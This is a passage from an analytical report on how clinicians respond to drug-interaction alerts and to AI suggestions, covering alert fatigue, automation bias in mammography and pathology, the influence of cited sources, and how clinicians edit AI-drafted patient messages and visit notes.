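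The gap is larger for drug interactions. Nanji and colleagues judged 12% of these overrides appropriate. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), a team that also included Nanji, judged 68.2% of 496 overrides from the same years appropriate. They sampled only the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, so one might expect a lower share than 12%. Different samples may explain part of the difference, but it is hard to believe that they explain all of it.

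Some overrides are dangerous. Among those that Slight and colleagues judged inappropriate, 28.5% put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure or very low blood pressure, and 16.5% put them at risk of heart damage. Only five of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked for harm from inappropriate overrides, and all five reported an increase. These findings do not show whether alerts make patients safer overall. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a review of research up to the end of 2024, found only eight controlled studies of interaction checking and describes its effect on patients as unproven.

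### One hundred alerts

Suppose 5 of every 100 alerts are warranted. A clinician who overrides all 100 is right 95 times but misses all 5 warranted alerts. A colleague who reads each alert might act on 4 of the 5 warranted ones and needlessly change 2 correct orders.

| Per 100 alerts | Overrides everything | Reads each alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warranted alerts heeded | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Unwarranted alerts overridden | 95 of 95 | 93 of 95 |
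| Override rate | 100% | 94% |
| Overrides that were appropriate | 95% | 99% |
| Correct responses | 95% | 97% |

The two clinicians look similar in the last three rows but differ in the first, which is the catch rate applied to the clinician's own orders. A study that samples only overrides, like that of Nanji and colleagues, can't calculate this rate because it leaves out the warranted alerts that clinicians heeded. The share of overrides that are appropriate also depends heavily on the share of alerts that are warranted. If only 1 alert in 100 were warranted, a clinician who overrode every alert without reading it would be overriding appropriately 99% of the time.

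Overriding every alert can be a sensible policy. If an alert takes ten seconds to read, a clinician spends more than three minutes for each warranted alert they find. That time is worthwhile if the alert prevents a serious bleed, but probably not if it concerns a slightly cheaper brand. However, the policy is based on the average quality of the alerts, so a clinician who follows it won't notice when a particular alert matters. To dismiss a single alert sensibly, the clinician needs a fact about the patient, such as that they have taken both drugs together for years. To distinguish this kind of judgment from blanket overriding, one has to check whether the clinician responds differently when an alert is warranted.

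Park and colleagues judged only 28 of their 382 alerts warranted, about 7%, and doctors heeded 13 of those (46%). Of the 354 unwarranted alerts, doctors responded inappropriately to eight (about 2%), apparently by following them, and the researchers couldn't judge the response to another six. These rates give a *d′* of about 1.9, where zero means no ability to tell warranted alerts from unwarranted ones, so the doctors were not dismissing alerts blindly.

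Doctors still missed more than half of the warranted alerts. The researchers judged 92.4% of all responses appropriate, but overriding every alert unread would have scored 92.7%. With only 28 warranted alerts, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 64%. The study covered 20 drugs picked because doctors often override their alerts, and it left out drug interactions, so the figures describe this sample better than the hospital as a whole. The researchers also agreed only moderately on which alerts were warranted.

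A similar result from primary care is harder to interpret. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* reports that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit, and that the doctor had acted in none of those cases. The true catch rate may be above zero, because the study examined the drugs on patients' medication lists and would have missed any alert that a doctor had heeded by changing the prescription. The same article suggests that doctors were handling most of the other interactions properly, for example by monitoring blood tests.

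### Is it fatigue?

The usual explanation for missed warnings is alert fatigue, a fall in attention after many alerts that needed no action. This is plausible, but researchers seldom measure fatigue. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that stated a criterion for deciding whether fatigue is present. That review used the number of alerts, which is the supposed cause of fatigue. Other researchers use the override rate, which is at best its effect. Neither measures a fall in attention. Even where the override rate is high, clinicians may have overridden most alerts from the first day because most were useless.

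Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall from an established baseline in the share of appropriate responses, after allowing for other causes. They also point out that tired clinicians should override every kind of alert at a similar rate. However, the clinicians in Nanji and colleagues' study overrode 29% of alerts about duplicate drugs and 85% of those about preferred substitutes. Ray and colleagues suggest that these clinicians may have underestimated the danger of drug interactions in particular, or that the interaction alerts were badly designed. If so, stating the danger more clearly would help more than reducing the number of alerts.

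Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for alert fatigue using the records of 112 primary care clinicians. If alerts overload people, clinicians who get more alerts, or more useless ones, should accept a smaller share of them. If people simply get used to an alert, acceptance should start high and then decline.

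The evidence fit the first version better. The study covered reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate, and each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats was associated with a 10% lower rate. The number of patients a clinician saw made no detectable difference. Acceptance fell after an early peak for only one of six newly introduced reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and patients who came late in the season had probably already been vaccinated elsewhere.

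Drug alerts were less informative because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so the acceptance rate could hardly fall further. Nearly a third were repeats for the same patient within a year, and clinicians who had overridden the first alert overrode the later ones 99.9% of the time. This could be a reflex, or it could be reasonable, since the patient may have been taking the combination safely for months. Ancker and colleagues did not judge whether any of the overrides were appropriate, so their results show that the acceptance rate falls as alerts multiply, but not that clinicians miss more of the important ones.

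A change of software at a Boston hospital gives better evidence, because the same alerts appeared before and after. *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018) covers Brigham and Women's Hospital's 2015 switch from its own record system to a commercial one. Drug interaction alerts that interrupted the doctor rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders, and acceptance fell from 30.7% to 6.2%. Some fall was to be expected because many of the new alerts were less important, but acceptance also fell for identical pairs of drugs. It dropped from 31.7% to 17.9% for the antibiotic ciprofloxacin with warfarin, and from 29.6% to 8.9% for the antidepressant citalopram with the stomach drug omeprazole.

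Nine months later the hospital hid the least severe interaction alerts, which halved the number of interaction alerts. Acceptance rose only from 9.1% to 12.7% for the most severe alerts and from 6.9% to 9.2% for the middle group, a smaller rise than expected if volume had been the main problem. The researchers conclude that fatigue is real but that other changes mattered more. This was a rather weak test of volume, though, because the total number of alerts, including those about doses and allergies, fell by only a fifth, from about 35 to 28 per 100 orders. Doctors who had learned to distrust the alerts may also have needed longer to change their minds.

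The new software differed in other ways that could explain the fall. The old system showed each alert as soon as the doctor picked a drug and made the doctor deal with alerts one at a time. The new one showed them together when the doctor signed the order, after most of the work on it was done, and let the doctor dismiss them all with a single click. It also no longer required a reason for an override.

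Fatigue may also come and go. Newton and colleagues (2026) describe it as varying in degree with the type of shift, the time of day and the clinician's mood. People approving a coding agent's actions catch less as a session goes on. If doctors also catch less as a shift goes on, a hospital's annual override rate would not show it.

### Which redesigns worked

Hospitals usually judge a redesign by whether clinicians accept a larger share of alerts, which can mislead. The careful reader in the example above accepts 6 alerts in 100. If the hospital removes 50 unwarranted alerts and the clinician behaves as before, they will accept about 5 of the remaining 50. Acceptance rises from 6% to 10%, although the clinician pays no more attention and catches the same four faults. They do save the time it took to read the other 50 alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override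 rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant alerts. Some or all of that drop could have occurred without any change in how pharmacists responded to alerts.

Sorting alerts by severity has produced one of the larger gains. The first version of the Boston hospital's old system interrupted doctors for every drug interaction. The hospital then divided interactions into three tiers. The software blocked doctors from ordering the most dangerous pairs together, interrupted them and required a reason for the middle tier, and showed a line of text for the mildest. Wright, Aaron and colleagues report that acceptance in the middle tier rose from 10% to 29%. For the most dangerous pairs it rose from 34% to 100%, but only because doctors could no longer override the alert.

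The commercial system also had three tiers, but they differed only in colour, icon and label. Doctors accepted 8.4% of its most severe alerts. Tiers may therefore work mainly by changing what the doctor has to do. The old system's tiers also removed the interruptions for mild interactions, so the effect of ranking alerts can't be separated from the effect of showing fewer at this hospital.

Hussain and colleagues note that blocking orders outright has sometimes kept patients from getting potentially life-saving treatment in time. A block also replaces the doctor's judgment with a rule, so it makes sense only for drug combinations that almost no patient should receive.

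Smaller changes have had mixed results. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance*, a review of 60 articles, cites one study in which clinicians accepted more alerts when the alerts were displayed more visibly, and another in which filtering out intermediate interaction alerts raised acceptance from 2.1% to 3.9%. Adding patient information does not always help. Clinicians in a randomised primary care trial accepted fewer alerts when the display included potassium levels associated with a dangerous excess. The review found contradictory results on whether more frequent alerts lower acceptance, and only nine of its studies tested a deliberate change.

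Sending alerts to pharmacists looks more promising. Hussain and colleagues compared 22 studies that had searched patients' charts for corrections. Doctors followed 39% of the advice that came in pop-up windows and 62% of the advice that came in other ways. Pharmacists received the alerts in four of the seven alternatives to pop-ups, and sending alerts to them was the only redesign that appeared to raise acceptance across studies. Sorting alerts into tiers, adding shortcuts for common corrections and requiring reasons for overrides showed no clear advantage.

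The pharmacists probably dropped irrelevant alerts before contacting anyone, so the doctors may have been responding to better advice rather than paying closer attention. This hardly matters for the patient, provided the pharmacist doesn't drop a warranted alert. But the pharmacist now has to find the few important warnings among the many useless ones, so someone should also measure what share of them the pharmacist catches.

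Pharmacists can also check the overrides afterwards. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a large teaching hospital whose software raised 38,409 alerts for very severe interactions between 2019 and 2021. Doctors overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists made a recommendation in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and doctors accepted 79.2% of those recommendations. The pharmacists' review therefore changed about one in forty of the overrides they reviewed.

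Prescribing two kinds of blood thinner together caused 49.8% of this hospital's alerts. Some of the false alarms occurred because the software checked for overlapping prescriptions over too long a period. It also did not use test results relevant to the risk, such as heart rhythm measurements. Correcting these rules would spare doctors many useless interruptions without requiring them to be more attentive.

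## Why experts accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice when the available evidence shows it is wrong. An AI system's suggested diagnosis, unlike a safety alert, may arrive before the doctor has decided on one, so the doctor has to find a reason to reject it.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that can result when experts accept wrong advice. A radiologist makes an error of commission by calling a harmless cyst suspicious because the software did, and an error of omission by overlooking a tumour because the software marked nothing. Omissions are harder to guard against because there is no mark on the screen to question.

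### From suggestion to agreement

People move their estimates toward the advice they receive. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again with an AI's estimate beside them. In a statistical model of their final answers, the experts' first estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's estimates had 0.44. An expert who first said 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would typically give a final answer a little under 30%.

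Rosbach and colleagues note that moving about halfway toward advice is generally rational if the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate, and that people usually move only about 30% of the way. However, the experts also moved toward the AI's estimates when these were poor, though less strongly. Human advice may have the same effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

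Advice also narrows where the expert looks. A radiologist reading a mammogram alone has to search the whole image, while software that marks suspicious spots shows them where to start. This helps when the marks are right. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reports that AI support led radiologists to pay more attention to suspicious areas and detect breast cancer more accurately. But if the tumour is somewhere else, the marks draw attention away from it.

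Disagreeing with an AI takes effort, because a radiologist who rejects its suggestion has to work out a better answer. It may also increase the radiologist's legal risk. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in hypothetical cases against a radiologist. When the radiologist had missed a brain bleed, 56% sided with the patient if the case did not mention AI, half if an AI had missed the bleed too, and nearly three quarters if the AI had found it.

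In a second experiment, 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist who had dismissed a correct AI warning. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% found a failure in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only after the warning, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said radiologists have an incentive to agree with AI "because the cost of disagreeing with it is too high".

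Neither experiment measured whether radiologists change their readings to avoid lawsuits. If they do, the pressure is uneven, because jurors were harsh on a radiologist who dismissed something the AI had found, but no harsher than usual on one who missed something the AI had also missed. A radiologist worried about lawsuits therefore has little reason to search further when the AI finds nothing.

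### Following a wrong suggestion

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides the earlier benchmark for errors of commission. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, a standard scale of breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. Beside each mammogram they saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI, but the AI was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

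| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years' experience (RSNA, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*), failed to correct over half of the wrong suggestions. If the rates in the table apply to the 40 test mammograms, the three groups rated about 62%, 64% and 71% of them correctly. Accepting every suggestion unread would have scored 70%, and only the very experienced group did that well.

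The drop from 80% to 20% does not measure how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because nobody read the mammograms without suggestions. Correct suggestions may have raised the 80% figure, and some of the 12 mammograms may have been difficult anyway. Sánchez also points out that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below its level without AI.

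Another experiment comes closer to an approval gate because participants had to accept or reject each recommendation. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, showed 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 fictional cases each, 11 of which had wrong recommendations. Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5% of the right ones, which gives a *d′* of about 1. About 66% of their decisions were correct, compared with 48% for someone who accepted everything.

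These participants had good reason to be suspicious, since the software told them after every case whether the recommendation had been right. They trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, yet accepted half of them. Some may have had doubts but no better diagnosis to offer. The exact rates are uncertain because the researchers recruited participants through a paid online panel without checking their licences, and counted 50 missing answers as rejections.

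### Missing what the software missed

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) studied errors of omission with a real commercial AI. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again with it six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers' median detection rate for these cancers fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Because the same people read the same images with and without AI, this is better evidence of harm than Dratsch and colleagues' comparison.

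The set also included 14 cancer-free mammograms that the AI had wrongly flagged. The readers correctly cleared 39% of these with AI, compared with 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when unaided, but only two did with AI. The AI had marked three spots on it, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and these low scores may have reassured the readers.

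Eye-tracking offers a partial explanation for the missed cancers. On those images, the readers' eyes settled on 0.44 points per second with AI, compared with 0.47 without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that Taib and colleagues interpret this as reduced search effort. But this rate fell by only 6%, while the detection rate fell by nearly half. Readers may have looked at some of the tumours and judged them harmless because the AI had not marked them. They also flagged fewer healthy women, so they may have become more reluctant to call anything suspicious.

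A reviewer approving a draft has the same difficulty when the draft leaves something out. Every line of a treatment plan can be correct while a necessary drug is missing. To notice the omission, the reviewer needs their own idea of what the plan should contain, which they can't get from reading the draft.

### What a convincing citation does

An obvious remedy is to show reviewers the evidence behind the advice, but they may still give up right answers. In a dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians saw a language model's sources along with its answers. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and only one did worse. But across 736 decisions, they also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The published counts imply that 17 of these changes followed wrong advice, and that the model's answer was right in the other six.

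Before giving a final answer, the physicians judged whether each cited passage supported the model's answer. When a physician and the model had disagreed and one of them was right, these judgments strongly predicted the physician's final answer.

| Situation | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physician first wrong, model right: physician adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
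| Physician first right, model wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Relying on supportive citations was generally reasonable. On questions that three physicians rated, the model was right 92.9% of the time when at least two of them found a supportive citation, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. Checking a cited passage may also be easier than answering the question. But a passage can concern the right disease and drug without establishing that the answer is correct. Chanda and colleagues think the physicians did not reliably distinguish relevant passages from ones that established the answer. Someone who confirms that a passage is relevant may feel that they have checked the answer.

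When a citation seemed to support the model's answer, physicians gave up their own answer in 77% of cases where the model was right and 65% of cases where it was wrong. Their decision to switch therefore depended only weakly on whether the advice was correct (*d′* of about 0.3). Without a supportive citation, they switched in 34% of cases where the model was right and 8% where it was wrong (*d′* of about 1.0).

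Physicians in the second group, whose resistance was high, also rejected correct advice in 33 of 50 cases, apparently because the citations did not persuade them. They reached the right answer in 40 of their 75 disagreements with the model, whereas accepting its answer every time would have given them 50.

The figures on wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. The 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong advice that physicians resisted was 17% to 53% with a supportive citation and 79% to 100% without one. The intervals do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference, but its size is uncertain. The researchers also did not assign supportive citations at random. The physicians rated the citations after seeing the model's answer, so some may have found the answer convincing for other reasons and then judged its sources generously.

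Some independent evidence supports a causal effect. Chanda and colleagues cite research in which even randomly selected citations raised people's trust in a language model's answers. However, that research measured the stated trust of non-experts, not medical decisions.

### When explanations are easy to check

Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easier than solving the problem alone, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). A radiologist can quickly inspect a spot that software marks on a mammogram, but checking a diagnosis may take nearly as much reasoning as making one. Sánchez suggests that this difference could explain why AI has helped doctors more consistently with detection than with open-ended diagnosis, but no study in that review tested the idea.

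Citations don't necessarily meet this condition, even though a passage takes little time to read. In Chanda and colleagues' study, it was easy to see that the passage was relevant, but deciding whether it proved the answer required medical judgment.

Visual explanations did not prevent automation bias in the imaging experiments either. Experts followed wrong advice even though the interface in Dratsch and colleagues' study could show a heatmap over the mammogram and the pathology software displayed the cells it had detected. Neither experiment included a version without explanations, so the explanations may have reduced the bias, increased it or had no effect. Liu and colleagues conclude from their review that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

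### Does experience protect?

Experience partly protected the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study. The very experienced group corrected more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the inexperienced group and did just as well when the suggestions were right, so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more likely to reject it. Given what they believed, the inexperienced radiologists had good reason to defer to the AI. They gave its accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill a two, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*.

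In the pathology study, too, more experienced participants relied less on the AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), reliance fell by about 0.06 at each of three steps up in experience, from under five years to more than 15. This measure covers both right and wrong advice, so it does not show that the experienced pathologists were better at telling them apart. If they ignored both more often, they would also have lost some of the benefit of the right advice.

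Inexperienced clinicians may gain the most from AI and also be harmed the most by it. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* cites a Taiwanese study in which AI improved the performance of the most junior readers the most. Removing AI from junior staff would therefore deprive them of correct suggestions as well as protect them from wrong ones. Long experience did not prevent omissions among the NHS readers.

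An expert's confidence is an unreliable guide to whether the AI's advice is right. The pathology experts' average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 5 with AI support, and those who were more confident while using the AI also tended to rely on it more. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found that clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not, but their confidence did not follow the AI's accuracy. Reviewers who ask a colleague for help only when they feel unsure may therefore not ask when they most need it.

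### Does training protect?

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

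Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. The physicians' preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones. Only half of the recommendations in the flawed group contained errors, so a 14-point fall in the average implies a fall of about 28 points on the affected cases, if the other cases were unaffected.

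The physicians could choose whether to consult the AI, and about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The wrong recommendations therefore probably affected those who read them more than the group average suggests.

Physicians in the trial were still susceptible to wrong advice after taking this course. As Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it cannot show whether the course helped. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested an additional nudge with 72 physicians who had AI training.

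The trial also lacked a group without AI, so it does not show that the flawed recommendations left physicians worse off than they would have been without AI. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier randomised trial in Pakistan, found that physicians with access to a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those who had only conventional resources. The two trials involved different physicians, so their scores are not directly comparable, but the earlier result makes it plausible that even partly wrong advice could leave some physicians better off on average.

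### Better averages, new errors

Defenders of AI assistance can accept all the evidence of automation bias and still argue that doctors should use it. Suppose the AI is right in a share *q* of cases. If its advice raises the doctor's accuracy by *g* in those cases and lowers it by *l* in the rest, then

change in average accuracy = *qg* − (1 − *q*)*l*.

If a screening AI misses 10% of cancers and readers become 32 percentage points worse at detecting those, overall detection falls by 3.2 points. A 3.6-point improvement on the other 90% would offset that. Taib and colleagues chose a test set in which the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers, so the harm affected their overall result more than it would with a more accurate AI.

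The best evidence for this reply comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. If AI had also made readers miss many more cancers overall, more women should have been diagnosed between screenings. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

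Reviewers can do better on average with AI without catching its mistakes, because the gain can come entirely from cases where the AI is right. The gains and losses also fall on different patients. If AI leads a radiologist to miss a cancer they would otherwise have found, the extra cancers found in other people don't help that patient.

The pathology study shows that the choice of accuracy measure can matter. With AI, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds. But doctors use these estimates to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour cells for a genetic test. Rosbach and colleagues set a threshold of 25% and counted the cases where experts crossed it in the direction of the AI's estimate. Of 67 such changes, 29 corrected an error and 38 introduced one.

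Those 38 changes make up about 7% of the 560 assisted estimates. This figure understates how often experts gave in to wrong advice, because the 560 include many cases where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. But some experts might have crossed the threshold anyway when they judged the same image a second time, and the study had no group that repeated the task without AI. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it raised their average error from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points.

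A small shift across the threshold can have serious consequences. If a pathologist overestimates the share of tumour cells, the laboratory may test a sample that contains too little tumour DNA and miss a mutation. The patient's doctors may then choose the wrong treatment, even though the pathologist's estimates have become more accurate on average.

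## AI-drafted messages and notes: what clinicians change

Language models now draft replies to patients' messages and notes of patients' visits, both of which clinicians used to write themselves. These drafts contain many statements to check, whereas a pre-filled prescription may contain one number, so a clinician can correct one sentence and miss an error in the next.

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes the message workflow at a large Dutch hospital. A patient writes through the hospital's online portal. One model sorts the message by topic, and another drafts a reply from the message and parts of the patient's record, such as allergies, medicines and future appointments. The clinician sees the message and the draft together and chooses to start from the draft or from a blank reply. They can't send the draft directly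 from this screen.

The clinician can check the draft against the patient's message and the record, but neither helps if the patient left out something important. In that case, the right reply may be to ask the patient a question.

*For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes how an ambient scribe, software that records and transcribes the consultation, produces a transcript from which a language model drafts the visit note. The clinician edits and approves the note before it becomes part of the patient's record.

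Unlike many reviewers, a clinician checking a visit note was in the room and can compare the draft with what they remember and with the opinion they formed before the draft existed. But memory fades, and some products delete the recording automatically, so the clinician can't always go back to it.

### Ignoring, rewriting and sending untouched

When a clinician ignores a draft and writes their own reply, the draft's faults don't reach the patient, but this doesn't count as catching them, because the clinician may never have read the draft. Rewriting a draft shows that the clinician at least worked on the text, while a draft sent unchanged may have been checked carefully or not at all.

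In the early trials, clinicians did not use most of the drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies, including a 2023 pilot at Stanford. The 162 clinicians in that pilot used an average of 20% of drafts. They reported less mental strain, but their replies took as long as before. At another health system, clinicians used 12% of more than 21,000 drafts.

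A third group of clinicians used 17.5% of drafts and sent only 2.6% with few or no changes. If both figures refer to the same drafts, clinicians ignored about 82 of every 100, reworked about 15 and sent about 3 more or less as written. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that clinicians in live pilots used few drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending.

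Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues found higher use in the Dutch hospital, where 100 clinicians sent 919 replies over 16 weeks in 2024. The clinicians started from the AI draft in 529 replies (58%). They kept more than a tenth of the draft's text in 43% of those, or about a quarter of all replies.

| What the clinician did | Replies | Words in draft (median) | Words in reply (median) | Total time (median) |
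| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Started from a blank reply | 390 (42%) | 49 | 34 | 157 s |
| Started from the draft, kept less than a tenth | 302 (33%) | 50 | 37 | 171 s |
| Started from the draft, kept a tenth or more | 227 (25%) | 53 | 54 | 153 s |

The middle row is the least certain. The researchers sorted replies by a word-overlap score, and suspected some clinicians had opened the draft by mistake and then deleted it. But on a second overlap score, the median match was 58% for replies in this row, compared with 16% for replies started from blank. Some of these clinicians probably kept more of the draft than the table shows.

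In one exchange from the study, the draft advised a patient who had had norovirus to wait until three weeks after the symptoms before sending in a stool sample. The clinician's rewrite recommended four weeks, explained what might follow if the result was high, and added some sympathy. The change from three weeks to four is a medical decision, but it would not affect the study's figure for "words adjusted", which compares only the lengths of the draft and the reply.

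Clinicians who kept a good part of the draft saved no significant time. They took a median of 53 seconds to start their reply, compared with 34 for those who started with a blank reply. They then spent 74 seconds writing, compared with 88. The extra 19 seconds before writing are roughly enough to read a 53-word draft once, which leaves little time to look things up in the record. However, a clinician who knows the patient may not need to, and others may have checked facts while editing.

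The drafts seem to influence replies even when clinicians edit them. Replies that kept at least a tenth of the draft were about as long as the draft, while replies written from scratch were about 20 words shorter. Clinicians chose which drafts to use, so the patient messages may also have differed between the two groups. Hu and colleagues describe a more controlled test in which six cancer specialists answered 100 invented patient messages. With AI drafts, their answers became longer and more alike, much as default quantities make prescriptions more alike. About 7% of the unedited drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death, so editing mattered a great deal in that test.

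Examples from another trial in the same review showed physicians keeping the draft's pleasantries and changing its substance. This suggests that at least some clinicians edit the content that matters most, unlike a nurse who softens the greeting but misses a wrong dose.

### Would clinicians rewrite each other just as much?

Heavy editing can reflect poor drafts, but it can also reflect differences between clinicians. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) at Dartmouth tried to measure both in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, which they presented in July 2026. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes the work as an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians.

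About 144,000 of those conversations served as training data. The researchers tested the models on 700 messages, 100 of them partly synthetic, and no clinician edited a draft. Instead, a language model compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written separately, and estimated what the clinician would have had to delete and add. The researchers combined the two into one score,

*F* = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*),

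where *P* is the share of the draft that matches the clinician's reply and *R* is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already covers. They read the score as the share of editing work that the draft would save.

The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with extra instructions, scored 0.26 on the partly synthetic messages. About a fifth of its text matched the clinician's reply, and it covered about 43% of what the clinician wrote. A smaller model the team trained on the hospital's messages scored 0.25. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it scored 0.24.

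By this measure, a colleague's reply would need as much editing as the best AI draft. Much of the rewriting in the live pilots may therefore reflect differences of opinion or style rather than faults in the drafts. The score is also a poor measure of editing time, because deleting a paragraph is much faster than writing one. Tim Burdick, a physician on the team, told Dartmouth that a message needing 75% editing might take longer to fix than to write from scratch. He guessed that drafts would help substantially once physicians had to edit less than 30% of the content. The team plans to measure editing time in later work.

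Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, but only 2% of drafts from three small models without special instructions or training did, a difference that matters for safety. The same models included a treatment plan in 82% of drafts, compared with 19% of clinicians' replies. Dartmouth gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took an acid reflux drug and wrote about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medicine might require a change in diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

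### What clinicians change in visit notes

Clinicians use much more of the text when the draft is a visit note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot in 2024 at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 volunteer physicians produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe. Physicians changed 9% of the words in the median note and left 14.9% of notes unedited. These figures come from the scribe's vendor and cover only 960 notes, because technical problems prevented the hospital from getting note-level data for the rest.

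One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words, and another changed 69.3%. In a 500-word note, 1.9% is about ten words, enough to correct a dose and a date, while 69.3% means rewriting most of it. The physician who changed less may have been careless, or may have had simpler visits and weaker preferences about style. Specialty explains some of the variation, since the median was 8.3% in family practice and 34.4% among ear, nose and throat doctors, though the second figure is based on 21 notes.

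Whether 14.9% untouched is alarming depends on how many drafts were sound. The physicians also rated 356 drafts for errors and had no concerns about 68% of them. If the other notes were similar, far more drafts were fit to sign unchanged than physicians left alone, so every untouched note could have been a good one. Some could equally have contained serious errors. The physicians rated 19 of the 356 drafts (5.3%) as containing an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. One draft included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another wrongly recorded that the patient had diabetes.

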